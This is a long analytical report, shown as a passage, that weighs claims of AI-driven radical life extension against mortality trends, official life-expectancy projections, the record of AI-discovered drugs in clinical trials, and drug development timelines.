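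In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, Hong Kong and the United States. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that the longest-lived populations have gained an average of six and a half years since 1990, a little less than the seven and a quarter that Oeppen and Vaupel's trend would have given over the same 29 years. But the gains slowed during the period. According to ABC News, the average gain was about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 and 1.5 in the 2010s, with almost none in the US. By the Gompertz formula, the two average gains correspond to death rates falling by about 2.25 and 1.35 percent a year.

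Olshansky argues that medical advances have been accelerating but each one adds fewer years, because the people they save are ageing and soon face other diseases. His team calculated how long Japanese women would live if rapid life extension had happened. About one in five would live past 120 and 6 percent would reach 150, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous. Amodei's prediction goes much further, with an average lifespan of 150.

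South Korea and Hong Kong are exceptions to the slowdown. Their gains accelerated, and the researchers suspect this is because both places made their large gains only in the past 25 years, according to Scientific American. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, replied to the study in the same journal. The institute's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024) summarises their view that further progress will be difficult but that researchers shouldn't ignore more optimistic scenarios.

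Period life expectancy can also mislead, because a bad decade may have little effect on how long people eventually live. Andrade and colleagues therefore followed birth groups in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent, and no birth group was forecast to reach an average of 100.

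Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so the study tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods predicted lives that were too short. For the leading country, errors of that size could explain between 13 and 79 percent of the gap between the forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method, so most of the slowdown forecast by one method could be due to its bias.

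A stronger argument is that more than half of the slowdown comes from ages under 5, which everyone in the study had already passed, so that part doesn't depend on forecasts. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future fall in death rates at every age, the Swiss gain rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year. But doubling is much less than Amodei's tenfold speed-up, and they acknowledge that medical breakthroughs could make their forecasts wrong.

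In the European data, average annual gains in life expectancy fell from around 100 days before the mid-2000s to 55 in 2018–2019 for men, and from 72 to 35 for women. But gains were fairly steady in the leading tenth of regions, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that life expectancy hasn't reached its limit. The evidence for this is stronger for men. In the region with the longest-lived men, life expectancy rose by 96 days a year in the 2010s, slightly more than the quarter of a year that Oeppen and Vaupel found for record female life expectancy. In the region with the longest-lived women, it rose by 48 days a year, about half Oeppen and Vaupel's rate.

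The leading regions also change over time. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. A region can climb the ranking because healthy, well-paid people move there, in which case its rise is weak evidence of how much longer anyone can live. Bonnet and colleagues note that improvement has slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s.

Much of the European slowdown occurred between ages 55 and 74. For women that age, the yearly fall in the chance of dying shrank from 2.1 percent in the 1990s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and for men it shrank from 2.0 to 1.2 percent. Between ages 75 and 84, it stayed near 1.5 percent for both sexes. If ageing were the main obstacle, progress should have slowed first at older ages, so this pattern is some evidence against Olshansky's explanation. These figures don't cover people over 84.

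Other data also suggest a slowdown in late middle age. *The slowdown in mortality improvement rates 2011–2017* (Djeundje, Haberman and colleagues, 2022) found that death rates in 21 developed countries had fallen more slowly since 2010, particularly above age 50. The World Bank found that death rates for people under 70 fell more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s at almost every level of national income.

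Some causes of the slowdown are habits that could change. Bonnet and colleagues mention alcohol, drugs, poor diet and inactivity, and link rising female mortality in western Germany to the late arrival of smoking there. The OECD's *Mortality and the Provision of Retirement Income* also links smoking to slow gains among women in the US, Denmark, Canada, and England and Wales. Better habits could therefore restore some of the lost pace without new medicine, but they would not make death rates fall much faster than they did in the past.

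### The AI claims as yearly rates

The table shows how long each assumed reduction in mortality would take at the benchmark rate of 1.5 percent a year, and how fast death rates would have to fall to achieve it in ten years.

| Assumption | Total cut in death rates | Time needed at 1.5% a year | Yearly fall needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's halving | 50% | 46 years | 6.7% |
| Amodei's hope for cancer, applied to every cause | 95% | 198 years | 26% |
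| Bostrom's main case | 97.2% | 237 years | 30% |
| Average lifespan of 150, by curing disease alone | 99.8% | 411 years | 46% |

Even halving death rates in a decade would require progress at more than twice the pace of the fastest episodes above. At an ordinary pace of 1.5 percent a year, the halving would take 46 years, so an AI that achieved it in ten would bring it forward by 36 years.

Amodei's compressed century would be fast enough for Jones's model, since progress at ten times the benchmark pace would halve death rates in less than five years. But even a full century of progress at historical rates would not double life expectancy. A hundred years at 1.5 percent a year cuts death rates by 78 percent (0.985^100 ≈ 0.22), which adds about 17 years to life expectancy by the Gompertz formula. A century adds 11 years at the long-run American rate of 1 percent and 25 at Oeppen and Vaupel's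 pace. It would add 32 if people of every age had improved as quickly as American children did.

Death rates would have to fall uniformly by 6.5 percent a year for a century to add 75 years. AI would have to compress a century of much faster progress than the last one, or more than four centuries at the benchmark rate. Faster discovery also might not bring a proportional fall in mortality. American health spending rose from 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to 18 percent in 2024, according to the Social Security Administration, yet death rates since 1979 have fallen more slowly than over the whole period since 1900. Obesity and drug deaths explain part of this, so it is weak evidence about what better science could do, but it shows that spending more on medicine doesn't automatically make death rates fall faster.

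The other route to 150 is to slow ageing. If ageing had run at half speed from birth, the death rate would be 97 percent lower at 80 and 83 percent lower at 40, so the oldest people would benefit most. In the past, death rates have fallen fastest among the young. American death rates fell by 2.83 percent a year for children and 0.77 percent for people over 65. Among men in Western Europe, they fell by 2.3 percent a year between ages 35 and 54 and 1.4 percent between 75 and 84, which made death rates rise more steeply with age. For European women, the two declines were nearly equal.

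William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, agrees that medicine didn't slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but says that no strategies with that aim were in use (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits*, 2024). He concludes that past data can't show whether the ceiling on life expectancy can be broken. That is a good reason not to treat the historical rates as a limit on what AI could do.

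## What do official projections and expert forecasts expect?

American agencies project that life expectancy will rise from 79 years today to between 82 and 84 in 2056, and the Social Security Trustees project about 85 in 2100. The trustees' best estimate is that death rates will be 42 percent lower in 2100 than in 2025. That is most of the halving Jones assumes, without any AI breakthrough, but over 75 years rather than at once. Amodei's 150 years and Bostrom's 1,400 are far above every official scenario. The agencies' methods mostly extend past trends and make no separate allowance for AI, so their projections don't imply that they expect it to fail.

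### The projections

The Social Security Trustees publish three scenarios, named for their effect on the cost of pensions. In the low-cost scenario, death rates fall slowly, so people draw pensions for fewer years. Between 2025 and 2100, death rates adjusted for age and sex fall by 0.25 percent a year in the low-cost scenario, 0.73 percent in the intermediate scenario (the trustees' best estimate), and 1.28 percent in the high-cost scenario. At that pace, death rates would fall by 17, 42 and 62 percent over the 75 years, respectively, and would halve in about 280, 95 and 54 years.

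In *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65*, Bye, Morgan and Morris (2026) calculate period life expectancies of 81.2 years in 2050, 83.4 in 2075 and 85.3 in 2100 under the intermediate scenario. Allowing for later falls in death rates, they expect babies born in 2026 to live 84.3 years on average and those born in 2100 to live 89.1. The Gompertz formula gives a similar period life expectancy for 2100 of 85.1 years, compared with about 81 in the low-cost scenario and about 90 in the high-cost scenario.

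The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects a faster rise in life expectancy, from 79.0 years in 2026 to 82.3 in 2056. For 2056, the trustees project 81.7 years and the Census Bureau projects 83.8, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). The budget office's figure is higher than the trustees' partly because it assumes that after 2028 the death rate in each five-year age group will fall at its average pace from 1950 to 2019, a period that includes the rapid gains against heart disease. The trustees expect those gains to slow as the benefits of less smoking run out and the effects of obesity grow.

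The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is somewhat more optimistic. In April 2026 it assumed that death rates up to age 90 will fall by 1.1 percent a year from 2049. It projected that period life expectancy will rise from 83.3 years in 2024 to 86.0 in 2049 for women, and from 79.4 to 82.4 for men. Its life tables, published a month later, put the 2074 figures at 88.3 and 85.0. The tables also give cohort life expectancies for low and high variants, which differ from the main projection only in how fast death rates fall in the long term.

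| Long-term yearly fall in death rates | Girls born 2024 | Boys born 2024 | Girls born 2049 | Boys born 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (low variant) | 87.1 | 83.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 |
| 1.1% (main projection) | 90.2 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 89.6 |
| 1.9% (high variant) | 94.0 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 94.8 |

The average lifespan for these birth groups stays below 100 even in the high variant. But in the main projection, a third of girls and a quarter of boys born in 2074 reach 100, compared with the 2 percent of people who would at 2024 American death rates.

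The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), a summary of the UN's latest population projections, puts world life expectancy at 73.3 years. Catching up with the UK's average of about 81 would add about eight years, roughly as much as halving every death rate. Much of the world could therefore gain as much from medicine and living conditions that already exist elsewhere as from the AI breakthrough in Jones's model.

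### How the agencies make them

Most projections start from how fast death rates have fallen at each age. The demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter developed a widely used method that extends those trends indefinitely, so the projections depend on the year the historical data start. For many years they recommended starting from 1900. In 2015 they suggested 1950 instead, which makes projected death rates over 65 fall somewhat faster.

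The trustees use more judgement. They set a long-term rate of decline for each combination of five age groups and six causes of death, and their model moves from recent trends to those rates by 2050. They assume progress will be slower than in the past for children and faster for people over 85. They expect only modest gains against dementia, because the government researchers their actuaries consulted were pessimistic about breakthroughs. The low-cost scenario uses a third of the long-term rates. The high-cost scenario doubles them, so it doesn't represent any particular medical advance.

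The ONS fits a model to deaths from 1975 to 2024, separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. It then moves each age's rate of mortality improvement towards a long-term rate, closing half the gap by the ninth year and all of it by the 25th. The ONS chooses the long-term rate after consulting experts, so the rate of improvement after 2049 is a judgement informed by the data.

Neither method assumes that medical breakthroughs will stop. The American mortality record since 1900 reflects the effects of antibiotics, blood pressure drugs and bypass surgery, so anyone who extends it assumes that advances will continue at roughly the old average pace. But extending the trend can't produce a break larger than any in the record, so a forecaster who expects AI to make death rates fall several times as fast as before has to add that effect separately.

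The agencies take a position on the maximum lifespan. In the British projections, the yearly improvement in death rates shrinks with age from 91 and reaches zero at 110, so death rates above 110 never fall, even in the high variant. The Social Security Administration accepts simple extrapolation for workers' productivity, where technology has no apparent limit, but argues that biology limits how far human mortality can fall. Its actuaries think a longer maximum lifespan would require a fundamental change to the ageing process, which they say may be possible, but they see "no clear evidence" that it will happen within 75 years. An average lifespan of 150 years would require such a change, so the agency and Amodei disagree on this point.

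The actuaries are also cautious because they expect health spending to grow more slowly than it has since 1960, which would slow the fall in death rates. An AI that made treatment much cheaper, or made the whole economy grow by 10 percent a year, would weaken this argument without affecting the biological one.

### Do any of them allow for AI?

The Social Security actuaries list 20 factors that will affect future mortality, including new drugs, new diagnostic techniques, obesity and climate change, but not AI. The Congressional Budget Office names advances in medical technology as a source of uncertainty but doesn't mention AI in its discussion of mortality, and neither does the ONS in its account of its assumptions.

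One official document does mention AI. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), an article from the UK Government Actuary's Department, which advises on public pensions, lists AI-enabled diagnostics among innovations that could change life expectancy, alongside obesity drugs and new treatments for Alzheimer's disease and cancer. This is a much smaller role than the one Amodei describes, in which AI does the research itself. The department keeps its central assumption in line with the ONS's, so mentioning AI didn't change that assumption. The article also notes claims that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, but calls them highly uncertain and contested by many experts.

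The department has a strong financial reason to forecast mortality accurately. The British government has promised public service pensions worth about £1.3 trillion, and a change of a few tenths of a percentage point in the yearly fall in death rates can shift the cost by billions. Halving death rates would give a 65-year-old American about 25 more years of life instead of 20, which would make a pension last more than a quarter longer. If actuaries thought this was likely soon, they would want governments to prepare for it.

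However, forecasters' record is not good enough to settle the matter. *Calibrating tomorrow* describes how they underestimated British life expectancy from the 1980s to the 2000s, when treatment of heart disease improved faster than they expected. After progress slowed around 2011, their forecasts became too optimistic. Changes in ordinary medicine and public health were enough to cause both errors.

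### What the experts they consult think

In 2016, a group of medical researchers and clinicians at Johns Hopkins University estimated how fast death rates would fall between 2009 and 2040. For people aged 85 and over, they expected death rates from heart and circulatory disease to fall by 0.5 percent a year for women and 0.6 percent for men, compared with the trustees' long-term assumption of 1.5 percent. Their estimates for cancer and respiratory disease were close to the trustees'. But they made these estimates before AI could do much in biology, so the study is poor evidence about what AI will change.

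Panels that reviewed the trustees' methods in 2015 and 2019 both recommended assuming that death rates fall 1 percent a year in the long term, compared with the 0.71 percent the trustees were using in 2015. The 2019 panel also recommended assuming little or no improvement in the near term. At 1 percent a year, death rates would halve in 69 years instead of 95.

The ONS most recently consulted a panel of demographic experts in November 2025, first by questionnaire and then in a meeting. The questionnaire asked what forces were affecting mortality, what trends and life expectancies the experts expected in the short and long term, and how far the variants should differ from the main projection. The ONS did not find strong enough evidence in their answers to change the 1.1 percent rate. On the panel's advice, it raised the high variant from 1.5 to 1.9 percent a year and left the low variant at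 0.5. The ONS attributes the change to general uncertainty and the possibility of substantially faster improvement. It does not name a technology, so the change should not be read as a forecast about AI.

All these experts were choosing between rates of roughly 0.5 and 2 percent a year. People who expect radical change tend to give a date or a probability instead, as Aubrey de Grey does for longevity escape velocity, so the two groups' forecasts are hard to compare year by year.

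### The projections beside the AI assumptions

The table compares the official figures with the assumptions about AI. Lifespans are period life expectancies at birth unless noted otherwise. Where an agency's figure is a life expectancy for a single year, the Gompertz formula gives the approximate fall in death rates.

| Projection or assumption | Average lifespan | When | Total fall in death rates |
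|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Trustees, intermediate | 81.2 | 2050 | about 18% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 82.3 | 2056 | about 26% |
| Census Bureau | 83.8 | 2056 | about 35% |
| Office for National Statistics, women | 88.3 | 2074 | about 36% |
| Office for National Statistics, men | 85.0 | 2074 | about 40% |
| Social Security Trustees, low-cost | about 81 | 2100 | 17% |
| Social Security Trustees, intermediate | 85.3 | 2100 | 42% |
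| Social Security Trustees, high-cost | about 90 | 2100 | 62% |
| Jones's halving, in his model | 200, up from 100 | As soon as AI is in use | 50% |
| Halving every American death rate | about 87 | As soon as AI is in use | 50% |
| Amodei's doubling | 150 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | 99.8%, if by curing disease alone |
| Bostrom's main case | 1,400 further years | At launch | 97% |

The trustees' high-cost scenario projects a larger cut in mortality by 2100 than Jones does, but Jones assumes a faster decline.

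The trustees' figures also show how much Jones's fixed baseline matters. Suppose that without AI the death rate fell from 1 percent at the trustees' intermediate pace until it reached 0.5 percent after 95 years and then stayed there, while AI would bring the whole cut at once. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent a year, the world without AI is then worth 380 in Jones's formula instead of 325, which lowers the cutoff from 29 percent to 17 percent (1 − 380/458). This still assumes the same death rate at every age. The same correction would lower the cutoff of about 12 percent found with real death rates.

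### How to read the gap

The trustees give a best estimate of what will happen, while Jones and Bostrom give the death rate that would follow if advanced AI succeeded and calculate the chance of success separately, so someone could accept both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI raises life expectancy to 150 by 2100, and otherwise it reaches the trustees' 85.3. The average of the two outcomes is about 92 years, but the most likely outcome is still 85.3, and a central projection would be the same as it is now.

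Official methods also respond slowly by design. To keep its projections stable and comparable, the Office for National Statistics changes an assumption only when it has strong justification. It warns that its variant projections are not upper and lower limits. The American projections use death rates up to 2024, which few AI-designed treatments could have affected. Agencies using these methods would probably miss the start of a real break from past mortality trends.

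Still, the gap means that the larger assumptions need more justification. Demographers who study the same death records disagree about whether American life expectancy will rise by about three years or about five in the next three decades. None of the official scenarios comes close to 150 years, so support for that figure has to come from evidence about what AI can do in medicine. Amodei's essay doesn't give the death rates by age and year that readers would need to check his prediction over time.

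His compressed century can be turned into such a schedule. If ordinary progress lowers death rates by 1.5 percent a year and AI fit a hundred years of it into ten, death rates would fall by about 14 percent a year. Among Americans aged 75 to 84, yearly deaths per 100,000 would drop from 4,264 to about 3,670 in the first year and 940 after ten. At the trustees' pace for people over 65, they would fall only to about 4,235 in the first year. Annual death statistics would show a difference that large almost immediately, long before anyone could know whether people would live to 150.

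## What has AI drug discovery delivered so far?

AI has made it faster to choose and design new drugs, but nobody has shown that the resulting drugs work more often than others. In late 2026 no AI-designed drug had regulatory approval. The two furthest along were for psoriasis, a skin disease that seldom kills, and a lung disease that causes at most 2 or 3 percent of deaths. The clearest case of AI helping a drug save lives is an older arthritis pill that software identified as a possible treatment for Covid-19.

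### What "AI-discovered" can mean

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. To develop a drug, a company must choose a target, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in animals and people. A drug may count as "AI-discovered" if software helped with either of the first two steps.

AI can help choose a drug's target or design a molecule for a target already chosen. Choosing the target is harder, because it amounts to a new theory of what drives a disease. The software searches data on genes and proteins for candidates that researchers have overlooked. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion, is an example of molecule design. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the molecule as AI-designed, but its target, the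 protein TYK2, was already the target of Sotyktu, a rival pill on the market.

Some people also use the term "AI drug discovery" when software matches an old drug to a new disease. This saves the most time, since doctors already know the drug's side effects, but it can only find uses for molecules that already exist.

These labels don't show how much of the work AI did. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review of such programmes, concludes that AI helped to rank targets and improve molecules, but that getting those molecules into trials still took extensive chemistry and laboratory testing. It warns against treating the list of AI drugs in trials as evidence that these drugs will fail less often than others.

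### One drug from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the best test case because AI helped both identify its target and design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which leads the trials, reports about 5 million patients worldwide and an average survival of three to four years after diagnosis.

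Rentosertib's developer, the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and another to generate and refine a molecule that blocks it, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The company's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from finding the target to choosing a molecule for formal safety testing in about 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, estimates that this would take three to four years by traditional methods. The saving of about two years comes from a single project that the company chose to publicise.

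The target may be the more interesting result. Zuojun Xu, the trials' lead investigator, says in an Insilico Medicine statement (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes TNIK as a well-characterised target. Both can be true if scientists knew the protein well but hadn't connected it with fibrosis. If so, the software found a new use for existing knowledge, which is valuable but easier than working out unknown biology.

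Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and how the body handles the drug, and Insilico ran it for rentosertib in 78 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. In the first part, phase 2a, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites to four groups, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Three groups took different doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks and one took a placebo. Patients could stay on their standard medicines.

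The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. Researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can exhale after a full breath, which falls as the disease progresses. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients on the highest daily dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9. Patients on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6.

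These averages are very uncertain because each group had only about 18 patients. The groups differed by about 119 millilitres, but combining the two intervals gives a plausible range for the difference of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance. The quality-of-life data were also inconclusive.

Insilico skipped phase 2b, in which companies usually confirm a drug's effect and dose in more patients, and went straight to phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The first patient received the drug in September 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites for a year and run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Its main measure is again lung capacity.

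Even a successful trial may not show that rentosertib helps people live longer. If average survival is three to four years, about a quarter of patients would die within a year. If the trial has two groups of 160 patients each and the drug prevents a quarter of deaths, there would be about 40 deaths on placebo and 30 on the drug, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Trial patients are often healthier than average, so there may be even fewer deaths.

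### Do these drugs succeed more often?

A few individual drugs are too little evidence to judge AI drug discovery, so researchers count how many AI-discovered drugs pass each phase of clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the best-known count in 2024. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had finished phase 1 and 21 of them had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry. In phase 2, only about 40 percent succeeded.

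*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, attributes the difference between phase 1 and phase 2 results to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests how well the body absorbs and tolerates a molecule, so a drug can pass without helping patients. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests the theory that acting on the drug's target will help patients.

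Even the phase 1 advantage might not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional drug of similar novelty, but the 2024 count included no such matching.

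There is much less evidence from phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook counted ten completed trials by AI-focused companies, apparently all in phase 2. A 40 percent success rate would mean four successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent.

Sources also disagree about the industry's usual phase 2 success rate. Several reviews put it at 40 percent, which would mean AI has no advantage. PitchBook puts it at 29 percent, which would give AI a clear lead. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* uses the 29 percent average in a newer comparison from 2026, in which 45 percent of AI companies' drugs advanced from phase 2. It cautions that the data are limited. The newer figure is slightly more favourable to AI than the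 old one, but much of the apparent lead still depends on which industry average is used.

| Drugs | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 40–65% | 29–40% | Varies by disease | About 8–12% |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 48.2% | 29.0% | 50.5% | 7.1% |
| Cancer | Not given | Not given | Not given | Below 5% |
| AI-discovered, to the end of 2023 | 80–90% | About 40% | No record | Unknown |
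| AI companies, 2026 figure | Not given | 45% | Too few | Unknown |

The neurology and psychiatry rates come from *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), and the overall figure is the product of the three phase rates. A drug in these fields with AI's 88 percent chance of success in phase 1 and ordinary chances afterwards would have a 13 percent chance overall. Raising the phase 2 rate to 40 percent as well would make it 18 percent. BioSpace reports 18 percent as a possible future success rate for the industry, up from 8 percent. This would be a large improvement, but part of it depends on those ten trials, and all of it assumes that AI drugs do as well as others in phase 3.

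Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials, even though he has a commercial interest in saying otherwise. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, find that AI may cut the time needed for early discovery by 30 to 70 percent, while the chance of approval stays at about 8 to 12 percent.

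### Approvals and failures

Zasocitinib could become the first AI-designed drug to win approval. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports two phase 3 trials in which 61.3 and 51.9 percent of patients on zasocitinib had at least a 90 percent improvement in their psoriasis after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 percent on placebo. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an older drug, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the share on Sotyktu. Takeda says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

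These results show that AI can help produce a better molecule for a target already known to work. They provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, which curing Alzheimer's disease or most cancers would probably require.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a software vendor's review. This doesn't count new uses of existing drugs.

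Several drugs have failed along the way:

- DSP-1181 had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts.
- BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI, failed in 2023.
- REC-994, from the American company Recursion, was for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Recursion gave it up in 2025, along with several other programmes, after early improvements on brain scans didn't last.
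- SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug from the software company Schrödinger, caused two deaths, and the company halted it in August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

About nine in ten drug candidates fail, so four failures don't show that AI does worse than conventional methods. But safety was not the main problem in the first three. Like the success rates, this fits a pattern in which AI companies have been better at making tolerable molecules than at knowing which ones will help patients.

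Isomorphic Labs, the company through which Demis Hassabis hopes to cure disease, has no clinical results. It began in November 2021, and The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet taken any of its drugs. The company expected its first human test by the end of the year. That November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, and Hassabis said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials".

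Isomorphic says its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier system, at predicting how drug-like molecules fit the hardest proteins. No independent group has replicated this result. If it holds up, it will improve the design of molecules, where AI is already strongest. A McKinsey report cited in Emirates 24|7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* found that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025 but was concentrated on tasks like molecule design, with much less going to proving that drugs work.

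### Has any of this reduced deaths?

The strongest case is baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help people with Covid-19 and proposed baricitinib. Britain's large RECOVERY trial later tested it in hospital patients. About 12 percent of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of those who received only usual care. The FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022.

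AI therefore played a modest role in a treatment that saves lives. Chemists had designed the drug without AI, its safety was well known, and other doctors were trying drugs of the same type against Covid-19. No AI-designed drug has comparable evidence of saving lives. The trials of zasocitinib measured its effects on skin, and those of rentosertib have measured lung capacity.

Rentosertib could still save lives, but pulmonary fibrosis causes only a small share of deaths. If 5 million people have the disease and live three to four years on average, 1.3 to 1.7 million of them die each year, including those who die of something else. That would be 2 to 3 percent of the world's 62 million deaths. A complete cure would add about three months to average life expectancy by the Gompertz formula, but there is no sign yet that rentosertib cures anyone.

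The other drugs in trials target more common causes of death, especially cancer. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes this focus largely to the large amount of data on the proteins involved. But each cancer drug usually helps only patients with a particular type of tumour, so these drugs could prevent a much smaller share of deaths than cancer causes.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials between 2015 and 2023. At success rates of 8 to 18 percent, between 6 and 14 of them would reach patients. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and American death rates have fallen by 0.8 percent a year since 1979. Even if new drugs caused that entire decline, a rough estimate is that 14 average drugs would produce a one-time drop in death rates of about 0.2 percent. The number of AI drugs in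 trials has grown since 2023, but ten times as many would still lower death rates by only about 2 percent. In Jones's model, a 2 percent cut raises the acceptable extinction risk by about one percentage point.

A fairer estimate assumes that every drug company had the same gains. Suppose AI brought every new treatment forward by two years, as it may have done for rentosertib. With death rates falling 1.5 percent a year, they would then be about 3 percent lower at any given time than without AI, adding about four months to life expectancy. Suppose instead that AI doubled the number of drugs that succeed, and that new drugs caused all of the past fall in death rates. Death rates would then fall by 3 percent a year and halve in about 23 years instead of 46. Even this generous estimate is far short of the tenfold speed-up Amodei predicts.

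### Today's tools and tomorrow's AI

An optimist can reply that the record of today's software doesn't test the models' assumption. Rentosertib's designers used specialised software to search data and propose molecules, while Amodei has in mind a system that does the research itself, and Bostrom supposes something more capable still.

This is a good reason not to treat the present success rates as a ceiling. It also means that successes so far, such as AlphaFold and rentosertib, give little support to predictions about future AI, including predictions that it will cure ageing. The weak phase 2 results do matter for Jones's argument, because it relies partly on what AI already does in drug discovery.

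Finding molecules is no longer the main obstacle to developing drugs. Most drugs fail because researchers don't know in advance which changes to the body will help patients. A more capable AI would have to learn this from better experiments or better models of human biology. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told an audience in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, City News Service reports. He still said he wouldn't be surprised if phase 3 trial results were predictable within five years.

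Some companies already try to predict clinical trial results. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several drugs before their results were known, and it has been right on five out of six. Coin flips would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time, so the result is promising but could be luck. The forecasts also concern drugs that have already reached late trials, about which researchers know a lot.

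If software could identify, before any human testing, the 8 to 12 percent of drugs that now win approval, the same number of trials would produce roughly 8 to 12 times as many useful drugs, close to Amodei's tenfold speed-up. But researchers would also need 8 to 12 times as many good candidates to put into those trials, and forecasting software can only choose among the candidates it is given.

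## How much could AI shorten clinical trials?

Testing a new drug in people and getting it approved takes about ten years. AI could plausibly save about three of those years by finding patients faster and closing the gaps between trials. Better drug design would shorten this process mainly for treatments with large and immediate effects. Industry-wide figures show no saving yet, and development took longer in 2025 than in 2024.

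### Where the years go

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the length and cost of each stage using data from 2000 to 2018. Because stages overlap, the table counts the months from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months | Cost of a successful drug | People per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
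| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | $11.8 million | None |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 51 |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 235 |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 630 |
| Review by the FDA | 16.2 | $2.6 million | None |

The stages add up to 9.8 years. A successful drug costs about $173 million to develop, including studies after approval. Failed drugs raise the cost per approval to $516 million, and the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime raises it to $879 million. That forgone return is about 40 percent of the total.

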